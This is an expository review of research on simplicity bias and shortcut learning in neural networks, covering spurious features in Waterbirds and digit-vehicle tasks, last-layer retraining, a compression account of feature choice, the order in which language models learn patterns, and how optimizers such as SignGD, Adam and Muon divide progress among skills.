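Availability also matters in more realistic pictures. The Waterbirds dataset places photos of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues made the background more predictive while keeping the bird 99% predictive. On images where the two disagreed, the network's accuracy fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on these images.

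### Features that a network represents but doesn't use

A network can recognise the bird and still do poorly on images where the background doesn't match it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The score for each class was approximately the sum of a contribution from the bird and another from the background, so a mismatched background could lead to the wrong answer if its contribution was larger.

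These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, and may have learned about birds there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a second digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label, while the top digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. They then tested whether a probe could identify what was in the bottom half from the output of the network's last convolutional layer, just before the final classification.

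| Agreement between top digit and label | Bottom half: digit or clothing | Bottom half: vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Network answers from the top digit; probe reads the bottom half well | Network answers from the top digit; probe does not reach high accuracy |
| 99% or 95% | Network learns the bottom half; probe comes close to the best achievable accuracy | Same |

Shah and colleagues' result therefore holds under the conditions they tested, but it depends on the digit predicting the label correctly in every image. If the digit is wrong in 1% of the images, a second feature that is always right keeps an average signal of about 0.02, by the earlier starvation calculation. However, the networks ignored the seven-band features despite many exceptions. This contrast suggests that exceptions help a network learn the second feature only if learning it is easier than memorising the exceptions.

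When the digit predicts the label perfectly, training may even remove information about the photo from the network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports some evidence of this in a version of the task with ten kinds of digit and ten kinds of photo, where networks seemed to lose random features they had at the start of training.

Another re-examination did produce networks that use the vehicles, but not through ordinary training. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the original digit-and-vehicle task. Swapping in the digit from the other class caused nearly 100% errors, and swapping the vehicle made almost no difference. Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same data. After each round, the method found the three strongest input directions in every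 weight matrix and added them to a list $\tilde V$. In later rounds, it removed these directions from each update:

$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I - \tilde V\tilde V^{T}).$$

This removed more and more of the usable digit signal. Eventually, swapping the vehicle raised the error rate above 70%. The experiment shows that the network can learn the vehicles once it can no longer rely on the digits, which agrees with the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues measured on vehicles alone.

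Yunis also checked whether the swap test had missed a representation of the vehicle in the middle layers. A probe that combined five networks from early rounds identified the vehicle 65.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for five from late rounds. Chance is 50%, so even the early networks passed on some information about the photo. This is weak evidence that they had learned to recognise vehicles, because an untrained network also passes on some information about its input. The probe was also nearly as capable as the original network, so it may have done part of the recognition itself.

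### Retraining the last layer

If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining only the last layer should help. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed doing this with a small, balanced dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the method can reweight existing features but can't add new ones.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used this method to compare ordinary training with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. They measured accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds:

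| Training method | Before retraining the last layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's whole advantage disappeared, so it must have come from giving the bird more weight rather than from representing it better. On four image datasets and two text datasets, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after retraining. The text tasks used BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" were the shortcut.

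The type of pretraining strongly affected how well retraining worked. Some of the core features may therefore have come from the more varied pretraining data, where the shortcut was less reliable, so the results don't show that a network can learn every core feature from a small dataset with a strong shortcut. This is still encouraging for language models, because it suggests diverse pretraining can supply features that a later, narrower task would not teach.

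The repair also depends on knowing the shortcut. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the retraining data must be balanced across groups. When the shortcut is a water background, this means collecting images of water birds on land. For a web corpus, nobody has a list of all the shortcuts that a balanced set would need to cover.

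A network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for little of the variation in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variation, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. A researcher who looks only at the directions with the most variation might therefore wrongly conclude that a network hasn't learned a complex feature.

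### How dataset size changes the preferred feature

The preferred feature can also depend on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. Suppose you want to send someone the labels for a set of images they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total length of the message in bits is

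$$J(p) = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule $p$, and the sum is the cost of encoding the $N$ labels with its help. The theory predicts that a network will favour the rule with the shortest total. The cost of the rule is fixed, but the cost of the labels grows with every example, so a larger dataset can justify a more complex rule.

For example, suppose there are three ways to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with made-up costs:

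- **Colour** takes 100 bits to describe and is right 80% of the time. Encoding a label with its help costs 0.722 bits on average.
- **Shape** takes 2,000 bits and is right 95% of the time, at 0.286 bits per label.
- **A watermark** takes 10,000 bits, because the rule has to list many patterns. It is right 99% of the time, at 0.081 bits per label.

| Training examples | Colour, total bits | Shape, total bits | Watermark, total bits |
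|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **822** | 2,286 | 10,081 |
| 10,000 | 7,319 | **4,864** | 10,808 |
| 100,000 | 72,293 | 30,640 | **18,079** |

Shape takes 1,900 more bits to describe than colour but saves 0.436 bits per label, so it gives the shorter message after about 4,400 examples. The watermark gives a shorter message than shape after about 38,900 examples. If colour were right only 70% of the time, the switch from colour to shape would come after about 3,200 examples.

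The same reasoning applies to the digit-and-vehicle images. If the digit always predicts the label correctly, learning the vehicle saves no bits on any label, so no amount of data justifies the longer rule. If the digit is correct 99% of the time and the vehicle is always correct, learning the vehicle saves 0.081 bits per label. A vehicle rule that takes 2,000 more bits to describe then makes up for its extra length after about 25,000 examples. The theory predicts which feature the network uses, but not whether it also represents the other one.

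Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with all three features. To estimate the length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss during learning. By this measure, a feature that takes more examples to learn has a longer rule. They then trained networks on images in which the features competed, and found the dataset sizes at which the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, or from shape to watermark. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

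Costs measured in networks that had learned one feature at a time predicted which feature a network would learn when several were present, one of the clearest cases in which isolated experiments predict the outcome of competition. The theory assumes that a network learns only one feature, so it predicts a sudden switch. With several features present, the networks instead shifted gradually, probably because they could combine features near the switching point. The researchers also note that real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, and the theory doesn't yet cover those interactions.

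More data doesn't always make a network learn the feature a developer wants. Networks in the experiment relied most on digit shape at intermediate dataset sizes, where colour was too inaccurate and the watermarks were not yet worth learning. The watermarks depended on the source of the image, so a rule that used them could fail on images from a new source.

### Limited training time

The compression theory compares finished rules and leaves out whether training lasts long enough to find them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on digit shape later. Stopping early would therefore leave a stronger bias toward the colour shortcut, even with the same dataset. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias, while smaller batches,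 which make each update noisier, reduced it. The paper's theoretical analysis covers only one shortcut and one core feature.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) describes a way to study larger numbers of features. Each feature is the parity of half the bits in its own block. Longer blocks make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simpler networks without attention. Noisy features misled the transformers less easily, but the transformers had trouble with long parities, even very predictive ones. The MLPs kept improving on long parities as the amount of data grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

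In a test with a single noiseless parity, more data could make transformers less accurate. Test accuracy was lower in a setup with 240,000 examples than in one with 8,000. The larger setup also used a wider network and 20,000 training steps instead of 10,000. With batches of 256, it repeated each example about 21 times, compared with 320 times in the smaller setup. Accuracy on the training data also stayed low when the dataset was large, so the transformers were learning too slowly to finish in the available steps, not just overfitting. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the slowdown became smaller but didn't disappear.

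This limits how far the compression theory can apply to language models. A web corpus contains enough examples to justify many complex features, but a model that sees most of those examples only once may run out of training steps before it learns the features.

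## The order in which language models learn patterns from a mixed corpus

If training ends before a language model has learned all the patterns it could from its corpus, the order of learning determines which ones it misses. One account of this order was first proposed for image classifiers. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that a network first classifies its inputs using simple statistics and only later uses more complicated ones, a tendency they named distributional simplicity bias.

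### Low-order statistics first

Here, a statistic is simpler if it involves fewer input values. A first-order statistic describes one input value at a time, such as the average brightness of one pixel in photos of dogs. A second-order statistic describes a pair, such as how strongly two pixels brighten and darken together. Higher-order statistics describe larger groups.

Refinetti and colleagues worked out the sequence for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Let $m$ be the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, and let $C$ be the covariance within the classes, which describes how pairs of input values vary together. The neuron's weights $w$ pass through two stages:

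$$w \propto m, \qquad \text{then} \qquad w \propto C^{-1}m.$$

At first the neuron compares only averages. It then corrects for second-order statistics, and later a fourth-order term moves it closer to the best boundary.

One experiment on deep networks replaced the CIFAR-10 training photos with synthetic copies that preserve only some of their statistics. The simplest copy preserves the mean and covariance of each class. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on this copy classified real photos as accurately as a network trained on the photos themselves. Networks trained on two more realistic copies, made by image generators, matched the photo-trained network's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

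Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the idea to text. Let $x_{i,v}$ be 1 if token $v$ stands at position $i$, and 0 otherwise. Averages over the corpus are then frequencies:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{1,\text{New}}] = P(\text{“New”}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_{1,\text{New}}\,x_{2,\text{York}}] = P(\text{“New York”}).$$

This correspondence provably holds at every order. First-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, second-order statistics are the frequencies of pairs (bigrams), and $n$th-order statistics are the frequencies of sequences of $n$ tokens (n-grams).

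Belrose and colleagues then generated artificial text that matched the token frequencies or the bigram frequencies of the training data but had no other structure. They measured the loss of the Pythia models on this text at many points in training. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It reached its low point earlier on the token-frequency text than on the bigram text. The rise fits the conjecture, since a model that has begun to use longer patterns to predict tokens will do worse on text without them. The second fall seems to have a different cause. Late in training, the largest model's loss decreased over the course of each passage, which suggests that it was adapting its predictions to the passage's unusual statistics.

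### From word pairs to longer patterns

The same progression appears in real sentences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the word probabilities from 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram estimates from each model's training corpus. The models' probabilities correlated most strongly with single-word frequency at first, then with bigrams, then with longer sequences up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. This happened in transformers and two other architectures, on two corpora, and at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

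One explanation is that longer patterns take more data to detect. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives each n-gram length its own learning curve and predicts the curves from two measured properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. An estimate from $P$ training tokens has a random error of about $P^{-1/2}$, so a correlation stands out from the noise only if

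$$n^{-\beta} > P^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ were 1, a hundred times more data would let a model use ten times more context. The second property is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks with context length, roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$. Together, the two properties imply that the reducible loss falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, unless the model is even slower to make full use of the context it can already use. This derivation doesn't need a separate preference for simplicity.

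A model can keep shorter patterns after it learns longer ones. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of parameters that still predicts bigrams when all the others are set to zero. They froze the model and trained an on-off switch for each parameter, with a penalty for every switch left on. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, the predictions of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters (not counting the token embeddings) had a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

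This subnetwork matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions did. It remained important until the end of training. When Chang and Bergen removed it from fully trained models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. The search can also find bigram subnetworks in untrained models, though with lower correlations, so finding one is weaker evidence of its importance than the damage from removing it.

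### A learning order shared across models

N-grams are a narrow measure of what a model has learned. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked models' performance on 91 tasks during training. Of these, 53 were simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". The models came from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters.

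Liu and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint at which each model exceeded 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order in which the models learned the tasks. The mean rank correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The paper's text lists nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B.

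The models learned to copy and to answer simple pronoun questions early, followed by changes of case, word forms and translation. They usually learned a composite task no earlier than its components (54 of 76 cases), but in 19 cases they learned it before one component and in 3 before both.

The agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of "learned":

| A task counts as learned when accuracy first reaches | Models | Mean rank correlation | Range |
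|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 9 | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best on that task | 9 | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best on that task | 9 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the relative thresholds. A model whose best accuracy on a task is 4% counts as having learned it at 2%, which is mostly noise. The objection is fair, but fixed thresholds also have a problem. Tasks that never reach 80% tie for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks are counted as agreeing on the order. Some of the 0.81 may therefore come from models failing the same tasks rather than learning tasks in the same order. Comparing only the tasks that both models eventually learn would help separate the two.

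Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curve of a composite task without testing the model on that task during training. They recorded the model's internal state just before it gave correct answers, and averaged these states to get one vector per task. They estimated the held-out task's curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across nine models and 26 composite tasks, the mean $R^2$ (1 is a perfect fit) was between 0.68 and 0.84. Using only simple tasks for the estimate increased the average error in accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks thus share something in their timing that their components alone don't predict. The method needs the other tasks' curves, so it can't forecast a training run before it starts.

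### Comparing features across checkpoints

Accuracy curves don't reveal what changes inside the model. Sparse autoencoders can help, but one trained on an early checkpoint has no reason to number its features in the same way as one trained on a later checkpoint. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. For the same piece of text, it takes the activity $x_c$ from each checkpoint $c$, computes one shared set of feature strengths $f$, and uses them to reconstruct each checkpoint's activity:

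$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature has the same number at every checkpoint because $f$ is shared, but each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^c_{\text{dec}}$. If a feature's entries in that decoder are close to zero, the feature is absent from that checkpoint.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn to match verbs to their subjects. They estimated how much removing each feature would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 53%, 33% and 15%. For a feature that responds to plural nouns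 for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", the shares were 2%, 68% and 30%. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 82% of its effect at the last checkpoint, even though accuracy had levelled off long before.

A similar shift appeared in OLMo and in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early in BLOOM's training, an English-only feature marked the main verb. Later features more often worked across languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them. Exceptions included a feature for relative pronouns ("who", "que"), which was about equally important at all three checkpoints.

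The finding that features shift from specific to abstract rests partly on judgement, because the researchers labelled features by reading the text that activated them most. Features from early checkpoints were harder to interpret. The researchers also examined only one middle layer of each model.

A timeline based on a model's outputs can also date a pattern later than the model learned it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal state through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The internal state already contained the information needed to choose the plural verb, but the readout at step 1,000 couldn't yet express it. When they trained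 small models with a higher learning rate for the readout alone, this gap between internal state and output closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

In Pythia, the readout changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens). This period falls between the first two checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared. They measured each feature's importance by its effect on the output, so some of the change in importance between those checkpoints may have come from the readout.

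### Training more on examples learned late

If a model learns some patterns late, showing it more examples of them might even out the timing. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, tried this after analysing a simplified transformer. In their model, a feature is a direction in the input data, and its strength $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along that direction. While the network is learning a feature, its weight $v$ grows according to

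$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Starting from a small value $v_0$, this takes a time of about $\tau/(\lambda^2 v_0)$, so a feature with half the strength takes four times as long to learn. The network learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss drops abruptly with each one.

Gangavarapu and colleagues showed that sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favours solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, makes the learning times of different patterns more even. Because this optimizer takes a lot of compute, they tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a small model, recorded its loss on every example, and sorted the examples into two groups by how their losses changed during training. When training a larger model, they repeated or augmented the examples in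 the group with the higher average loss.

The experiments with this method fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on mathematical problems. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to 59%. The experiments don't show how the method would perform in pretraining on web text, where an example may have a high loss because it is garbled or unpredictable, and repeating it would waste training steps.

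The method fits the earlier account of gradient starvation, because examples without an easy cue preserve the signal for harder cues. But it can't show that models prefer simple patterns as such, because the "simplest" feature in the theory may just be the most common one. If a feature is present in a fraction $q$ of the examples, with size $\pm a$ and equally often positive and negative, its variance is $\lambda = qa^2$. Doubling how often the feature occurs doubles its variance, and the theory predicts that the network will then learn it in a quarter of the time.

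### Simplicity or frequency

The evidence from text is ambiguous in the same way. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these patterns happen to be simple in natural data. For n-grams, simplicity and frequency are linked partly by logic. Every occurrence of "New York City" contains "New York", so the longer phrase can't be more common than the shorter one. Belrose and colleagues show that statistics of order $n$ are n-gram frequencies, which makes the point exact, because extending a pattern to a higher order can't raise its frequency. A model that learned patterns purely by frequency would therefore also learn a phrase's parts no later than the phrase.

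However, complexity matters even when frequency is equal. In the images that joined digits to vehicles, both features appeared in every example, but the networks relied on the digit. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports a related effect in image classifiers. Their performance differed between groups with equal amounts of training data when one group's images were more complex for the model. These results don't measure how much complexity affects the order in which language models learn patterns from a web corpus.

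Some evidence from language models also suggests that learning order depends on more than frequency. LLM360's models Amber and Crystal were trained on very different mixtures, Amber mostly on natural language and Crystal on much more code. Liu and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.87 between the two models' learning orders. This is evidence against frequency as the explanation only if the corpora differ in how often each task appears, and they may not. For example, both may contain far more copying than translation.

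An experiment that separates the two explanations has to vary frequency and complexity independently. One way would be to add four artificial tasks to ordinary web text. Each would ask for the parity of certain bits, with a unique marker to identify the task:

| | Common: 1 in 1,000 documents | Rare: 1 in 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple:** parity of 2 bits | A | B |
| **Complex:** parity of 4 bits | C | D |

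If only frequency matters, the model should learn A and C together, and B and D together much later. If only complexity matters, it should learn A and B first. If both matter, it should learn A first and D last, and the order of B and C would show which matters more at these settings. The experimenter could then raise the frequency of D until the model learns it at the same time as B. The ratio of D's new frequency to B's would measure how much extra exposure makes up for the added complexity.

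The four tasks should have documents of equal length and reduce the loss by the same amount per document once learned. Otherwise a difference in gradient signal could be mistaken for a difference in complexity. Parity is a suitable task because ordinary text is unlikely to teach it. With translation or arithmetic, the model would also get practice from the rest of the corpus, and that practice would be hard to count.

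### Late or never

Learning simple patterns first doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning complex ones. Shah and colleagues found that networks failed to learn the harder feature in datasets where the easy one predicted every label, which left almost no loss for the harder one to reduce. Word pairs can't exclude longer patterns this way. According to Belrose and colleagues, a perfect bigram predictor would still have a loss of about 2 bits per byte on text with Pythia's bigram statistics, while good language models get below 1 bit per byte on real text. The remaining loss provides a training signal for longer patterns, so the model learns them later.

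In a training run of fixed length, a long enough delay has the same result as exclusion. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and a model learns a common pattern by step 1,000, it would need a million steps to learn an equally difficult pattern that is a thousand times rarer. That is about seven times the length of Pythia's training. The implicit curriculum study couldn't distinguish delay from exclusion either, because all the tasks a model hadn't learned by the end were tied for last.

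Longer training on the same mixture can show whether an easier cue is delaying a pattern or preventing the model from learning it. If accuracy on the late task eventually rises, the pattern was only delayed. If accuracy stays flat, the next step is to add examples in which the easier cue is missing or wrong. If the model then learns the pattern at the rate its frequency would predict, the easier cue had been preventing it from doing so. If the model still doesn't learn the pattern, there may be another cause, such as a lack of capacity or a pattern too difficult for the optimizer to find.

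## How the optimizer divides progress among many skills

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network with the Adam optimizer on two independent sparse parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made little progress on the rare task until it had finished the common one, and then learned the rare task quickly. They call this the domino effect. Gradient starvation doesn't explain it, because solving one parity task doesn't reduce the loss on the other.

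### Skills as directions in parameter space

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues built a simplified system, the geometry model. It gives each skill $i$ its own direction $t_i$ in the space of parameters. The level of a skill is the distance that training has moved the parameters $\theta$ along that direction from their starting point $\theta_0$:

$$s_i = (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot t_i, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i\,(1-s_i)^2,$$

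where $p_i$ is the skill's frequency. A skill starts at 0 and is fully learned at 1. Each skill has a separate term in the loss, as if no example required two of them. In the main experiment there were 1,000 parameters and two skills with directions at right angles, so moving along one direction left the other skill's level unchanged.

Under plain gradient descent, these two skills don't compete, because each advances at a rate that depends only on its own frequency and level. Under sign descent (SignGD), the sign-based rule described earlier, the common skill determines the direction of the step in most parameters. For example, if the common skill's gradient is nine times as large overall and the entries of both gradients follow bell curves, the rare skill has the larger entry in only about 7% of the parameters. This share grows as the network learns the common skill.

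Liu and colleagues compared three optimizers. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is plain gradient descent on random batches of examples.

| Optimizer | Size of the step in each parameter | Learning time as the rare skill gets rarer |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Proportional to the gradient | Grows roughly as one over the frequency |
| Adam, default settings | Recent average gradient divided by its typical recent size | Grows, but more slowly than under SGD |
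| SignGD | Always the same | Levels off at about twice the common skill's time |

In the geometry model, only SignGD reliably produced the domino effect, although Adam had produced it in the parity experiment. The model therefore explains the parity result only to the extent that Adam behaved like SignGD there.

Skills don't compete under SignGD if they depend on separate parameters, but they can compete if they share parameters, even when their directions are at right angles. Liu and colleagues showed this with four skills whose weights in the loss ranged from 1 down to 0.001. When each skill depended on its own parameter, SignGD learned all four at the same pace. When the researchers rotated the coordinates so that every parameter affected all four skills, SignGD learned them one after another. The rotation didn't change how SGD learned them.

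They found a similar effect in a real network, which had to output the squares of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, where $y$ was zero in 99% of the examples. When trained with Adam, the network took at least about twice as long to learn $y^2$ as $x^2$ in almost all of 100 runs. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, it learned both squares in about the same time in most runs.

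### Dividing a fixed rate of progress

The resource model describes the same competition without tracking individual parameters. Let $u_i = 1 - s_i$ be the unlearned part of skill $i$. The size of its gradient is proportional to $p_iu_i$, and the model assumes that each skill's share of the progress equals its share of the total gradient:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j + N_0}.$$

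Here $\eta$ is an effective learning rate, and $N_0$ stands for progress that goes to no skill, for example because noise makes the parameters bounce back and forth. If $N_0 = 0$, the skills' rates of progress add up to $\eta$, so the total rate stays constant even as the gradients shrink.

Dividing both sides by $p_iu_i$ leaves a right-hand side that is the same for every skill. Since every $u_i$ starts at 1, the quantity $(\ln u_i)/p_i$ is also the same for every skill at any moment. Writing this common value as $\ln C$ gives

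$$u_i = C^{p_i}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(n - \sum_{j=1}^{n} C^{p_j} - N_0\ln C\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of skills and $C$ falls from 1 towards 0 during training.

If two skills have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and $N_0 = 0$, the common skill is 90% learned when $C^{0.9} = 0.1$, which means $C \approx 0.077$. The unlearned part of the rare skill is then $0.077^{0.1} \approx 0.77$, so the network has learned about 23% of it. This happens at time $(2 - 0.1 - 0.77)/\eta \approx 1.13/\eta$. The rare skill is 90% learned at time $(2-0.1)/\eta = 1.90/\eta$, when the common skill is almost fully learned.

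| Frequencies | Rare skill when the common one reaches 90% | Time to 90%, common | Time to 90%, rare | Ratio of times | Ratio under plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 90% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 23% | 1.13 | 1.90 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2% | 0.92 | 1.90 | 2.1 | 99 |

When one skill is more common than the other, the main effect is that the common skill finishes sooner than it would if both were equally common, while the rare skill finishes only slightly later.

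The 23% also holds under plain gradient descent in the geometry model. Any rule that divides all the skills' gradients by the same number leads to $u_i = C^{p_i}$, and in plain gradient descent that number is constant. The timing differs, though, because the rare skill never speeds up under plain gradient descent, while in the resource model it speeds up once the common skill no longer takes most of the progress.

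Even a little waste weakens this advantage. With $N_0 = 0.1$, only 9% of the progress is lost at the start, but the times to reach 90% become 1.38 and 4.20, and their ratio rises from 1.7 to 3.0. The waste stays the same while the gradients shrink, so most of the progress is lost once only the rare skill is left to learn. The extra time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, as under plain gradient descent.

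Liu and colleagues found that larger learning rates, noisier gradients and smaller batches all raised $N_0$, but going from 10 to 100 tasks or changing how steeply the frequencies fell did not. Unpredictable tokens make gradients noisy when training on text, so the rarest skills in a diverse corpus may gain much less from a sign-like optimizer than the two-skill example suggests.

### When skills are learned strictly in turn

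Liu and colleagues also ran the geometry model under SignGD with up to ten skills, where the frequency of skill $i$ was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The network learned skills strictly one after another only when $\alpha$ was large, and even then only the first few. Otherwise the learning curves overlapped and were smoother.

This follows from the formula $u_i = C^{p_i}$. The outcome depends on how much rarer each skill is than the one before it, and under a power law the ratio of their frequencies approaches 1 further down the list.

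| Exponent $\alpha$ | Second skill when the first reaches 90% | Tenth skill when the ninth reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 87% |
| 2 | 44% | 85% |
| 4 | 13% | 78% |

If skill frequencies in a corpus followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, skills of neighbouring rank would be learned almost together. Skills far apart in rank would still be learned at different times, since the hundredth would be only 2% learned when the first reached 90%. Liu and colleagues found that, in multitask sparse parity with 500 tasks, the loss under the best Adam settings fell at a rate between those predicted for strictly sequential and fully independent learning.

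A network may also learn skills in sequence because one builds on another. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent tasks, which were two parities of two bits each and the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn the third task rapidly as soon as it had mastered the other two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. The first two skills had therefore helped with the original third task, even though the learning curves looked like those of competing skills.

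### Muon and equal progress

Muon is a newer optimizer that makes progress more even in another way. For each weight matrix, it uses a singular value decomposition to split the recent average gradient $G$ into separate patterns, then sets all their strengths to 1:

$$G = USV^{T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{update} = UV^{T}.$$

A weak pattern in the gradient, perhaps from a rare skill, therefore gets as large an update as a strong one.

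Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied the drawbacks of learning patterns at equal speed in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, as in Gangavarapu and colleagues' simplified transformer. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weakest first, because they have the least distance to cover.

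They then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position also indicated the label. When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the network trained with SGD mostly classified the image by the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. On test digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, but Muon did better when the training pixels were made brighter. Under SGD, the network learns the stronger feature first, which helps on this test if that feature is the digit's shape and hurts if it is the pixel.

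Equal progress can also stop a network from finding what several tasks have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. With SGD, it did almost as well on steps of −2 as on steps of +2, but with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2.

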